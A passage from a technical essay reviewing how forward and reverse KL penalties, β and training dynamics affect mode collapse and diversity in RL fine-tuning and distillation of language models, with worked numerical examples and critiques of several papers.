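The forward penalty is also looser on answers that the reference almost never gives. Suppose the earlier example, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, also has an answer D with a reward of 2 and a reference probability of one in a billion. D gets about 0.003% of the target under the reverse penalty but about 92% under the forward penalty, which averages over the reference's samples and so is barely affected by how the policy treats D. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if the reference gives D no probability at all, the reverse penalty's target also gives it none, while the forward penalty's target can still favor it. Training could exploit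 this only if the policy happened to produce D, but it is one more reason to regard the forward penalty as a different goal rather than a broader version of the same one.

### When the reward is a matter of taste

With graded rewards, a small β can make the policy almost always give the response that only a modest majority of people prefer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, study this for rewards learned from human comparisons. They use the standard Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which the odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂ are exp(R(y₁) − R(y₂)). If 60% of people prefer a suggestion of coffee and 40% prefer tea, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.

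With equal reference probabilities, the odds in the target are 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1 the target reproduces the 60/40 split. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5^10, about 58 to 1, and the split is roughly 98 to 2. A policy trained to match this target would almost never suggest tea, even if the reward model represented the population's tastes perfectly.

Xiao and colleagues focus mainly on a different cause of the same result. They define preference collapse as the virtual disregard of minority preferences, and they attribute its extreme form to a lopsided reference. If the reference favors tea by 99 to 1, then even at β = 1 coffee has a probability of only about 1.5% under the target, although most people prefer it. Lowering β to 0.1 raises this to about 37%, because the amplified reward offsets more of the reference's imbalance. No single value of β prevents both problems, because a small β exaggerates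 the majority's preference when the reference is balanced, and a large β preserves the imbalance when the reference is lopsided.

Lopsided references appear to be common. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and calculated how the reference split its probability between the two responses in each pair. The shares were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more even. They suspect response length is the cause, because the probability of a response shrinks roughly exponentially with its length. They also show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same general class doesn't remove the reference's influence.

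Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus removes the reference from the target, which is then proportional to exp(R(y)) alone and matches the learned preferences exactly. But most possible token strings are gibberish, and the reward model was not trained to score them. When Xiao and colleagues tried this on OPT-1.3B, perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty.

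According to GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, adding an entropy bonus of weight η to a KL penalty of weight β raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η). With η equal to β, the 15 to 1 odds between A and B would fall to about 3.9 to 1. An entropy bonus can therefore make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones without changing the reward, but it does the same for rare nonsense.

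### What counts as collapse

In the example with equal rewards, the target gives A 93.7% and B 6.2%. Whether this counts as collapse depends on whose definition one uses.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley use "distribution collapse" for the case where the optimal policy generates only the sequences with the highest reward. They say this happens without a KL penalty and that the penalty prevents it. They also consider a reference filtered to remove texts containing curse words, which they say involves "no degeneration". By that standard, the target for A and B is not degenerate. It also follows Bayes' rule, since evidence that supports two answers equally should leave their odds unchanged. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* defends the penalty in similar terms. The commenter argues that if one regards the pretrained model as a good predictor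 of the world, staying close to it is a principled choice, and feedback just picks out a particular conditioned distribution.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses an even weaker standard for avoiding mode collapse. Its proof that KL regularization prevents collapse relies only on the optimum giving some probability to every action the reference can take. This holds for every reward-tilted target, including the one at β = 0.001 in the table, where A's share is about 6 × 10^−43. At that share, A would appear about once in 10^42 samples, so the guarantee has no practical value.

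GX-Chen and colleagues ask for much more. B's 6% would presumably fail their definition of a multimodal target, even though it is up from 4%. They call the definition informal, and it doesn't specify how high the probability of each high-reward response must be. Their demand makes sense for discovering new proofs or drug candidates, where the goal is to get beyond what the reference model usually produces. The Bayesian defense also assumes that the reference's odds are meaningful. If A is fifteen times as probable as B only because it takes fewer tokens to write, there is little reason to preserve that ratio.

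But keeping a ratio of 15 to 1 cannot explain why a model loses diversity that it had before training. With a verifiable reward, the target multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is above one whenever the reference makes any mistakes (about 1.56 in the example). A policy that reached its target would therefore beat the reference on pass@k, at every k, for each training prompt that the reference sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. At β = 0.05, a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts would have a solution rate of about 99.8% in the target. If a trained model's pass@k at large k falls below its starting model's on such prompts, the cause must be in training or in what the policy can represent, not in the equal-reward target.

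The argument of GX-Chen and colleagues is thus strongest for graded rewards with a small β, where the target itself can eliminate a mode that the reference had. For equal rewards, it explains why the objective does not make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones. The target is then narrow only if the reference is already lopsided, a condition that appears in the paper's introduction but not in its abstract. If the reference gave A and B a probability of 0.32 each, the target would give them one half each.

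*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious about the role of the penalty in its abstract than the October 2025 preprint was. The preprint's abstract says that the usual intuition about the two KL directions does not necessarily carry over to reinforcement learning, and concludes that mode coverage "depends primarily on other factors", such as β and the relative scales of rewards and reference probabilities. According to the published abstract, the type of regularizer, the reward, the reference and β jointly define the target. The regularizer also determines which divergence training implicitly minimizes, so its role is "more nuanced than simply inducing generic mode-seeking or mass-covering behaviour".

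The revision fits the algebra better. At β = 0.05 in the table, the type of penalty alone determines whether A or B comes out ahead, so it is hardly a secondary factor. The new abstract also replaces "unimodal" with the claim that the targets tend to concentrate on a single high-reward region. But it still attributes diversity collapse to the objective "by construction" and says the collapse follows regardless of the algorithm used to optimize the policy. This is correct for the optimum whenever the target is narrow, but it leaves out policies that stop short of the optimum or miss it.

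If A and B start with equal rewards and β = 0.1, then by the log-odds formula, adding 0.27 to B's reward would cancel its disadvantage in the reference and give A and B equal shares. GX-Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA).

### Small β and no penalty at all

With a verifiable reward, the reward-tilted target approaches the filtered reference as β approaches zero. In the example, this limit is 93.75% for A, 6.25% for B and 0% for C. The forward penalty's target has the same limit but approaches it more slowly, because C's share shrinks only in proportion to β. The direction of the penalty therefore affects the target less and less as β approaches zero, at least when the reference gives the best responses some probability.

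With graded rewards, the target approaches the reference restricted to the responses that tie for the highest reward as β goes to zero. A learned reward model gives nearly every response a slightly different score, so only one response may remain. With a small β, the target can therefore preserve all of the reference's correct answers when they share the highest reward, but collapse to a single answer when a learned model scores them.

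Setting β to exactly zero, as some groups do, differs from letting it approach zero because the objective becomes the average reward alone, and every policy that produces only top-reward responses is optimal. In the example with equal rewards, a policy scores 1 whether it always answers A, always answers B, splits evenly between them, or copies the filtered reference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley say only that the optimal policy puts its probability on the best sequences, not how it divides that probability among them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the average-reward objective itself and treats the KL penalty as only opposing it. But when rewards tie, a collapsed policy and a varied one have the same score, so which one results depends on how training proceeds.

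A very small β is nearly as permissive. By the identity at the start of this section, a policy that always answers A falls short of the best possible objective by β times its reverse KL to the target, which is about 0.065. With a correct answer worth 1, the shortfall is 0.0065 at β = 0.1 and 0.000065 at β = 0.001, the latter being about the same as one additional wrong answer in 15,000.

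## Theory and small simulations: how training can miss the optimum

Even if a model can match its target, training still has to move it there from its starting point in small parameter steps. Forward and reverse KL produce very different steps once the model gives a mode almost no probability.

### How each direction repairs a missing mode

Take a softmax model with one adjustable score, or logit, for each outcome, and let q_j be its probability of outcome j. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, derive the slope of each loss with respect to the logit of outcome j. With p as the target and q as the model (the paper uses the letters the other way round), the slopes are

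forward KL: q_j − p_j

reverse KL: q_j · [ ln( q_j / p_j ) − KL(q‖p) ]

Gradient descent moves each logit against the slope of the loss. The forward and reverse KL slopes are both zero when the model matches the target, but the reverse KL slope also approaches zero as the model's probability q_j does, however large the target probability p_j is.

Suppose the target gives A and B probability one half each, and the model gives B a probability of one in a million. Forward KL raises B's logit at a rate of 0.5, while reverse KL raises it at about 0.000014, which is about 36,000 times slower. The bracket in the reverse formula grows in magnitude as B becomes rarer, but it is only about −14 here, too small to offset being multiplied by B's probability. If training time is the number of steps times the learning rate, forward KL takes about 14 units to bring B up to 25%, and reverse KL takes about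 39,000.

With exact gradients, reverse KL reaches the optimum. As long as every probability is above zero, the slopes are all zero only if q_j/p_j is the same for every outcome, which makes the two distributions equal. The loss in this example has a very flat stretch but no false minimum.

Real training with reverse KL relies on the model's own samples, and the factor q_j reflects how often outcome j appears in them. A batch of 100,000 draws from the model above has about a 90% chance of containing no B. If every sample is A, every log-ratio is ln 2. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract the average from these scores, which makes the gradient estimate zero. The normalizing constant Z is also unknown in reinforcement learning, so a constant gap of ln 2 can't be distinguished from a perfect match.

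Forward KL avoids this only if samples from the target are available. In distillation, one can sample from the teacher. In reinforcement learning, one usually filters samples from the reference policy instead, and if the reference assigns B a probability of one in a million, those samples will normally lack B too.

Tajwar and colleagues prove that reverse KL can favor some modes well before any mode's probability is close to zero. Suppose the target gives A and B 0.4 each and C 0.2, while the model gives them 0.1, 0.01 and 0.89. Forward KL raises B's logit faster than A's (0.39 against 0.30), so the gap between them starts to close immediately. Reverse KL raises A's logit about five times as fast as B's (0.25 against 0.05), so the odds of A over B, already 10 to 1, rise further before they fall toward the target's even odds.

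Tajwar and colleagues regard this as an advantage. A method that quickly moves probability onto one good response gets results sooner than one that raises all the good responses together, and in their experiments on-policy methods did best when the highest rewards lay where the reference policy rarely went. They also point out that practitioners often stop training early, so a method's behavior before convergence matters as well as its optimum. The theorem covers only a single step with exact gradients and a separate logit for each outcome, and it requires certain gaps between the probabilities. In a language model, shared weights could help or hinder a rare answer that resembles a common one.

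The same paper has a more general-sounding lemma, that on-policy reinforcement learning is mode-seeking, but its proof only shows that the objective is a reverse KL and assumes that reverse KL is mode-seeking. The gradient formula is much better evidence, because it explains why progress can be uneven even when the model can represent the target exactly.

### The price of a lost mode, in units of reward

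The lower bound given earlier implies that dropping a share m of the target lowers the regularized objective by at least −β · ln(1 − m). This loss is in the same units as the reward, so it is directly comparable to the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

| Share of the target dropped | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.069 | 0.0069 | 0.0007 |
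| 90% | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.0023 |

At β = 0.001, the objective penalizes losing half the target as much as one additional wrong answer in about 1,400, and losing nine tenths of it as much as one in about 430.

Such small penalties matter if narrowing benefits the policy at all. Suppose that concentrating on one solution method lets the policy answer one more question in a thousand correctly, because its weights no longer have to support the other methods. At β = 0.001, the gain of 0.001 exceeds the penalty for losing half the target, so the narrower policy has the higher objective. At β = 0.1, the penalty is about seventy times the gain. This trade-off is realistic for a network that shares its weights, although a perfectly flexible policy would never face it.

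A developer would also find this loss hard to notice on the training curve. For a policy that answers half its questions correctly, the average reward over 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.016, more than twenty times the amount by which losing half the target lowers the objective at β = 0.001.

A small β also slows the repair. The gradient of the regularized objective is β times the gradient of the reverse KL to the target, so at β = 0.001 the 39,000 units of training time in the earlier example become 39 million. Raising the learning rate a thousandfold to compensate isn't an option, because reward differences between good and bad answers don't shrink with β, and the updates they cause would become a thousand times larger. This quantifies Kruszewski and colleagues' concern that the reward comes to dominate the gradient. With weak regularization, the optimum can still contain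 every mode, but the gradient that keeps the policy there is tiny compared with the other influences on it.

### Equally good answers drift apart

Even without sampling errors, training on reward alone can widen the gap between two answers that are equally good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple formula for this. The paper considers a softmax policy with one logit per outcome, trained by exact gradient ascent on the average reward in infinitesimally small steps. If π_i is the policy's probability of outcome i, and the advantage a_i is that outcome's reward minus the policy's current average reward, then

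d/dt ln( π_i / π_j ) = π_i · a_i − π_j · a_j

The logit of outcome i rises at the rate π_i · a_i, its probability times its advantage, because the average reward weights each outcome by how often the policy produces it. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so the logit of the more common one rises faster.

In the earlier example with equal rewards, the policy starts with A at 60%, B at 4% and the wrong answer C at 36%. The average reward is 0.64, so the advantage of A and B is 0.36. A's logit therefore rises at a rate of 0.216 and B's at 0.0144. Solving the equations for the whole run, with no KL penalty, gives the following path.

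| Wrong answers (C) | A | B | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (start) | 60% | 4% | 15 to 1 |
| 10% | 87.3% | 2.7% | 32 to 1 |
| 1% | 98.1% | 0.9% | 105 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 332 to 1 |

B loses more than 90% of its probability even though it is always correct. The filtered reference would have raised B's probability to 6.25%. Both distributions earn nearly the full reward, so the difference comes entirely from the path that gradient ascent takes.

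The paper overstates the case for answers with equal rewards when it describes the divergence as exponential and the collapse as inevitable. The push on both answers is proportional to their advantage, which shrinks to zero as the wrong answers disappear. Late in the run above, the odds grow only with the square root of training time, so training time must quadruple for the odds to double. If every answer were correct from the start, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. When training uses samples, the drift practically stops once the batches contain only correct answers.

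The collapse seems to depend on the optimization algorithm, contrary to another claim in the abstract. The factor π_i comes from plain gradient ascent on softmax logits. The natural gradient, which rescales each step to account for how the parameters affect the distribution, would move each logit in proportion to its advantage alone. Two answers with equal rewards would then keep their original probability ratio.

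**Does a KL penalty change this?** According to the paper, the formula holds regardless of KL regularization, "as long as the objective remains expected return". Taken literally, that condition rules out the usual objective, because subtracting a KL penalty from the average reward produces a different objective. The formula keeps its shape only if one replaces each reward with the penalized reward

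R(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

and computes the advantages from that. At the reward-tilted target, the penalized reward is β · ln Z for every response, so every advantage is zero and the drift stops. The odds of A over B are then exactly those of the reference, 15 to 1. Any β above zero is enough for this, so for the regularized optimum the claim of inevitable collapse is false.

But we can infer little from that about a run of realistic length. At the start the policy equals the reference, so the penalty has zero gradient and the odds begin to widen as they would without it. At β = 0.001 the run stays close to the path in the table at least until wrong answers fall to 1%, which takes about 54 units of training time. At that point the reward still pushes the odds up about 130 times as hard as the penalty pushes them down. Returning to 15 to 1 would take at least tens of thousands of units.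 A developer who stops at 99% accuracy therefore gets odds of about 105 to 1, even though the objective's optimum is 15 to 1.

This may answer the earlier question of how a policy could lose diversity that its equal-reward target preserves. The calculation has just three outcomes and no shared weights, so only experiments can show whether this is the main reason language models lose diversity.

A small simulation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows the drift in a slightly richer setting. An agent moves across a grid toward one of two endpoints with the same reward, one reachable by 35 different paths and the other by 7. Training used GRPO with an entropy bonus. The agent found both endpoints early on but ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time. If the bonus rewarded entropy over complete paths, the best policy would use all 42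 equally and reach the first endpoint about 83% of the time, so training would have gone well past its optimum. (The paper's remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's frequency.)

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn consider a case with unequal rewards, where a model completes "We had a" with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for 0.5. They argue that PPO keeps raising the logit of "wedding" without limit, even though the difference in reward is fixed and modest. But without a penalty, always answering "wedding" is optimal, so the narrowness comes from the objective, and any successful training method would produce it. The outcome they consider more reasonable, about 62% "wedding" and 38% "party", is the reward-tilted target for β = 1 and an even reference. One commenter on their post says people often add KL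 or entropy regularization partly because the resulting optimum is easy to analyze.

### Two bumps fitted to two peaks

A softmax with one logit per outcome is an unusually easy case, because the only obstacle is slow training. Other flexible models can get stuck short of the optimum. Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, use the textbook target with two Gaussian peaks but also give the model two Gaussians, so it can match the target perfectly. Reverse KL is convex as a function of the distribution q, but training adjusts the means and weights of the model's two Gaussians, and the loss can have minima other than the perfect match as a function of those parameters.

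In their analysis, the peaks lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance R, measured in standard deviations of the bumps. They first fix the model's two weights at the correct values and train only the means, keeping them at distance R from the origin. Three numbers are enough to describe the training: how closely each of the two means points toward one of the target's peaks, and how closely the means point in the same direction. Below a critical distance R_c, the only stable endpoints have one bump on each side. Above it, another stable endpoint appears, with both bumps on the same side. The researchers call this mean alignment.

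Mean alignment happens because the entropy term pushes the two bumps apart with a strength that depends on how much they overlap. When the peaks are far apart, this repulsion becomes exponentially weak once the bumps separate a little. Each bump then moves toward a peak almost independently of the other, and where it ends up depends on where it started. Trying another random start can help in moderate dimensions, roughly up to R⁴.

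When the weights are trainable too, Soletskyi and colleagues find that the same failure arises in a different way. Both bumps first move toward the same peak. One reaches it and fits it well, and the other's weight then begins to shrink. Since the force on a bump's mean is proportional to its weight, the shrinking bump also slows down, so it may take a very long time to reach the uncovered peak. The factor q_j in the softmax gradient slows updates for a rare outcome in the same way.

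For moderately separated peaks, the second bump's weight eventually recovers and the model finds the target. Beyond a critical separation, the simulations ended with that weight gone. It is unclear whether the loss is permanent, because the paper's approximation for widely separated peaks gives a finite recovery time that grows roughly like e^(R²). That factor is about 500 at R = 2.5 and 8,000 at R = 3. If training ends before the weight recovers, the model misses the target either way. Modes were also lost more readily when the update method projected the weights back to a total of one after every step.

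The researchers then tried normalizing flows, neural networks that turn samples from a simple distribution into samples from a complicated one. In two dimensions, with a third of the target in one peak and two thirds in the other, a flow found both peaks at R = 2.5, so it was able to produce two separate peaks. But it could collapse onto one when they were farther apart, at R = 3.1. Across ten random starts per setting, flows had a critical distance similar to that of the Gaussian mixture, and it decreased as the number of dimensions grew. When the flow started from a distribution that already had two peaks, some random starts avoided collapse at all distances in every dimension tried, up to 128.

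Soletskyi and colleagues conclude that mode collapse comes from the optimization procedure, not from insufficient expressivity. The conclusion is well supported for these experiments, and it is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a flexible family makes the mode-seeking label irrelevant. However, a language model starts from a much better position. The bumps in these simulations start at random and have to move to the peaks, while a policy starts as a copy of its reference and already produces the reference's modes. Mean alignment therefore has no obvious counterpart in language models for modes that the reference covers well, but vanishing weight has one, because a policy can lose a mode it started with and then rarely sample it again.

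### When annealing prevents the collapse

If the gap between the peaks causes the problem, one can fill it in temporarily. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié, 2026) studies a method that first trains on a flattened version of the target and then gradually sharpens it. The flattened version is the target's density raised to the power 1/T and rescaled, where T is the temperature. The peaks merge at high T, and T = 1 gives the original target. Zhang and colleagues' shrinking noise, which helped their network recover seven Gaussians, works on a similar principle.

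The main simulation has a target in 512 dimensions, with R = 3 and 80% of the probability in one peak. The model's two bumps have trainable means and widths but fixed weights of one half each, so the model can put one bump on each peak but can't match the uneven target exactly. Without annealing, both bumps ended up on the same peak. Starting with bumps wide enough to cover both peaks didn't help, because they narrowed before they separated. Annealing from a temperature of 90 down to 1 over 25 units of training time put one bump on each peak. An appendix reports the same pattern with trainable weights.

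At temperatures well above R², the entropy term dominates and pushes the two means in opposite directions. At temperatures well below R², the repulsion is negligible and each mean moves to whichever peak is pulling it. Training therefore succeeds only if the means are far enough apart when the temperature passes through the region around R². From this, Fogliani and colleagues derive two practical conditions, that training must start at a temperature above R² and that the temperature must fall slowly enough. They measure the speed by the annealing rate, the logarithm of the starting temperature divided by the annealing time.

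The two conditions conflict when the training budget is fixed, because a hotter start then means faster cooling. The paper's approximate formula for the probability of collapse illustrates this with the settings above:

| Starting temperature | Annealing time | Probability of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no annealing) | – | 99% |
| 90 | 25 | 17% |
| 90 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 69% |

Annealing at very high temperatures is also inefficient, because the means separate fastest when the temperature is just above R². If the starting temperature is high enough, the probability of collapse depends almost entirely on the annealing rate. The researchers therefore advise people who don't know the distance between their peaks to raise the starting temperature and the annealing time together, so that the rate never increases.

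They tested the idea on normalizing flows in 128 dimensions, with 200 runs for each combination of starting temperature and annealing time. The flows always collapsed without annealing, and for a given annealing time there was again a best starting temperature. A target with five peaks showed the same trade-off. These experiments extend the evidence to a more complicated model, but all of the targets were still mixtures of Gaussians.

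The success of annealing supports the view that the problem is in the training, because annealing changes the number of modes recovered while keeping the final target, the direction of the KL and the model family the same. A rough equivalent in reinforcement learning would be to start with a large β and lower it gradually, since the reward-tilted target moves away from the reference as β falls. But that sequence starts from the reference, which may already favor some modes, whereas annealing starts from a distribution in which the peaks have merged, so we shouldn't expect the same protection for modes that the reference rarely produces.

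### The same label for preserving old knowledge

Lambert credits mode-seeking with preserving a model's earlier knowledge. The argument comes from Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Retaining by Doing*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that reinforcement learning did less damage to skills outside the training task. This surprised them because forward KL has a reputation for being mass-covering.

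They base their explanation on a simulation whose target has two Gaussian bumps, an "old" one for prior knowledge and a "new" one for the task. They scored the policy's coverage of each bump from 0 to 1 and measured how much old coverage it had lost by the time its new coverage had risen by 0.9. A policy with a single Gaussian lost 0.64 of its old coverage under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, in line with the usual intuition. A policy with two Gaussians, one of which started on the old bump, lost 0.12 under forward KL and very little under reverse KL. Reverse KL moved the spare Gaussian to the new bump and left the other in place.

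Which direction does better thus depends on how many modes the policy can have, but the number of modes has a larger effect than the direction. Giving the policy a second Gaussian reduced the loss by more than 0.5 under either direction, while switching the direction changed it by about 0.1 at most. The simulation also doesn't isolate the direction of the KL, because the forward KL runs sampled only from the new bump. A perfect fit to those samples would erase the old bump, whereas the forward KL optimum would keep both bumps if the samples came from both. Sampling only from the new bump does match how people normally fine-tune models, on data from the new task alone.

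Both results are compatible with the failures Soletskyi and colleagues found with randomly placed bumps, because Chen and colleagues start with one bump already on the old peak and another that is free to move. Reverse KL works well when the policy already covers what it should keep, but poorly when the policy has to find something it rarely or never samples.

The language model experiments point to sampling more directly. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured their accuracy on the other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. Supervised fine-tuning caused larger drops in accuracy than reinforcement learning, even when its training data was the starting model's own correct answers. Lowering the learning rate reduced the drops, but the models then learned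 the new task less well.

Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning (β = 0) left the balance of gains and losses about the same as with β = 0.05, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. This makes it hard to attribute that balance to reverse KL itself, because with β = 0 there is no reward-tilted target for the policy to approach. In both settings, the policy still learns from its own current samples.

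Lambert also says the key difference is which distribution the samples come from. On-policy updates to an output are proportional to how often the policy already produces it, so they tend to adjust existing behavior and leave the rest alone. This can protect skills the new task doesn't involve, but it can also leave a rare correct answer with almost no training signal.

Chen and colleagues then kept supervised fine-tuning but had the model generate new training data at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data). This substantially reduced forgetting, although training within each epoch still used the forward KL direction, because the model was imitating fixed examples.

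## Experiments that swap the direction in distillation

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to match the probabilities that another, the teacher, assigns to every possible next token at each position in a text. The teacher doesn't change during training, so researchers can replace forward KL with reverse KL and keep the same target. In reinforcement learning, reversing the KL penalty also changes the target. The main weakness of distillation as a test is that the student is usually much smaller than the teacher and may be unable to match it.

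### A claim that neither tendency appears

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* that when the student is a language model, reverse KL is not mode-seeking and forward KL is not "mean-seeking", their term for mass-covering. They say these behaviors require continuous distributions and a student with a single peak, whereas a language model's distribution is over discrete tokens and can have many peaks.

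Whether the distributions are continuous makes no difference, though, since Minka's example with two binary variables shows the same contrast.

Wu and colleagues' proof sets the slope of each loss to zero for every logit and concludes that the student must equal the teacher under either direction. It assumes that the logits at each position can move freely. When logits share weights, training can stall because their gradients on those weights cancel out, even though individual logits are still wrong. A student too small to copy its teacher has to end up in such a state. The students in their experiments each have less than a fifth of their teacher's parameters, and the proof doesn't cover them if that is too few to copy the teacher.

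They also ran toy simulations in which a student fits a single distribution. With either direction, the student matched the teacher after 200 epochs in one set of runs and 250 in another, although the figure in the introduction is "more than 50 epochs". Earlier, between epochs 5 and 25, forward KL fitted the head of the distribution (the most likely outcomes) better, and reverse KL fitted the tail better.

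A small calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and the student starts with one third each. Forward KL changes the first token's logit fastest, raising it at a rate of 0.37, and lowers the third's at 0.32. Reverse KL changes the third token's logit fastest, lowering it at a rate of 0.85. It also raises the middle token's at 0.28, although the student already overestimates that token. Reverse KL "fits the tail first" in the sense that it quickly removes excess probability from the tail. If the student starts with too little probability on a rare token, reverse KL restores it slowly, as in the earlier example of a missing mode.

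In their language model experiments, Wu and colleagues distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into a 120-million-parameter one, and a 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA into the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA. They trained on about 14,000 instruction-response pairs and scored the students with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a response's word sequence overlaps with a reference answer. Reverse KL scored higher in five of six comparisons and forward KL in the sixth, with gaps of 0.1 to 1.7 points. Some students did not closely match their teacher, scoring more than 12 points below it.

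Reverse KL also did not noticeably reduce variety. GPT-4 rated the diversity of five answers to the same question at 5.30 out of 10 for the reverse KL student and 5.23 for the forward KL student. This is weak evidence, because the difference is tiny and a model's rating is a crude measure of diversity, but it does not suggest mode-seeking.

Wu and colleagues attribute the practical differences between forward and reverse KL to short training, because people typically distill language models for only 10 or 20 epochs. But epochs in the toy runs are not comparable to epochs in real training. With 14,000 examples and batches of 32, 20 epochs are about 8,750 updates, while a toy that fits one distribution presumably makes one update per epoch. The toy results therefore don't show how long a language model would need to train before the two students converge, and the language model runs stopped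 too early to show convergence.

### What the scores reward

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found a much clearer difference. A student with 546 million parameters, distilled from a teacher with 1.82 billion, reached a cross-entropy of 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token in a text, so lower is better. The gap of 0.28 means the forward KL student gave the actual next token about 1.3 times as much probability on geometric average.

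This metric favors forward KL. Cross-entropy on a text equals the entropy of the text's distribution plus the forward KL from that distribution to the student. Forward KL distillation minimizes nearly the same quantity, with the teacher's distribution in place of the text's. A student that gives almost no probability to some plausible continuations gets a bad score even if everything it writes is good. The result shows that at least one of the students had not matched the teacher, since two perfect copies would have the same cross-entropy, but not whether the cause was the student's size or its training.

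ROUGE-L, by contrast, probably favors reverse KL. It compares a sampled response with a reference answer, so a student that rarely picks unlikely tokens makes fewer mistakes, and giving the same good answer every time doesn't lower its score. Forward KL could therefore do better on cross-entropy and reverse KL on ROUGE-L even if neither student matched the teacher better overall.

### Varying the direction and the prefixes separately

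Swapping the KL direction for whole responses also changes which text training uses to compare the two models. Forward KL between response distributions is a sum of next-token forward KLs, averaged over prefixes (the text so far) that the teacher wrote, while reverse KL is a sum of next-token reverse KLs, averaged over prefixes that the student wrote. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) varies the KL direction and the source of the prefixes independently, which gives four training objectives.

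They distilled Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into a student with 0.6 billion, training on mathematics problems for 1,000 updates. They capped training responses at either 128 or 4,096 tokens. For evaluation, they sampled three or five responses per problem on four benchmarks. The table shows their results with the 4,096-token cap, averaged over both teachers and all four benchmarks.

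| Who wrote the prefixes | Next-token KL | Accuracy per sample | Pass@k | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward | 31.7% | 47.2% | 4,589 |
| Teacher | Reverse | 33.4% | 46.5% | 7,755 |
| Student | Forward | 35.8% | 50.9% | 4,536 |
| Student | Reverse | 36.5% | 48.7% | 8,188 |

With either source of prefixes, reverse KL gave higher accuracy per sample and lower pass@k than forward KL. It also drove the student's average next-token entropy close to zero. The source of the prefixes affected entropy much less, so student-written text can't explain the drop. For accuracy, student-written text mattered more than the KL direction, adding about 3.5 points. After 128-token training, reverse KL's lead in accuracy was larger, at 3.7 points, and pass@k was about the same for both directions.

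On the two larger benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH500, reverse KL had the lower pass@k in all eight comparisons after 4,096-token training, but never by more than 1.6 points. The bigger gaps were on competition sets of 30 or 40 problems, where one problem is worth about 3 points. Because k was at most 5, pass@k would barely drop if the model lost a rare solution method.

The response lengths suggest that the reverse KL students had some problem besides a narrower choice of answers. Evaluation cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, and these students' responses usually reached or came close to that limit, even on grade-school arithmetic. If much of that text was repetitive, its tokens would be very predictable and would lower the average entropy, even if the student still chose among several methods at the start of its response.

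It is also unclear how Zhao and colleagues computed reverse KL. The main text describes an exact sum over the vocabulary, while one appendix describes an estimate from a single sampled token. At a given prefix, only the estimate has the problem of missing samples described earlier, which could add to any effect of the KL direction.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Zhao and colleagues then trained the distilled students with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. For the students that had undergone 4,096-token distillation from the smaller teacher on student-written prefixes, the reverse KL student's MATH500 score fell from about 45% to about 36%, while the forward KL student's rose from about 40% to about 45%. The researchers attribute this to the reverse KL student's low entropy, which limited its exploration.

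That may be part of the reason, but response length is another possible reason. Reinforcement learning capped responses at 4,096 tokens, and this reverse KL student averaged 8,189 tokens on MATH500, so most of its attempts probably hit the cap. The difference between the starting points is also uncertain, because the distilled students score only one point apart in the paper's final evaluation, at 47.4% and 46.4%.

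After 128-token distillation from the larger teacher, response lengths were more ordinary. The forward KL student rose from about 31% to 36%, while the reverse KL student started higher but also ended near 36%.

Changing the training schedule had a larger effect on pass@k than changing the direction. Zhao and colleagues kept reverse KL and student-written prefixes but started with short responses, raising the length limit only while the student's entropy stayed above a threshold. Averaged over the two teachers, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 40.1% and pass@k from 48.7% to 53.0%, and responses became about a third as long. Both scores are higher than forward KL's with the fixed 4,096-token limit. Reverse KL therefore doesn't necessarily lead to lower pass@k, although forward KL might also have improved with the same schedule.

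### Tokens where the teacher is undecided

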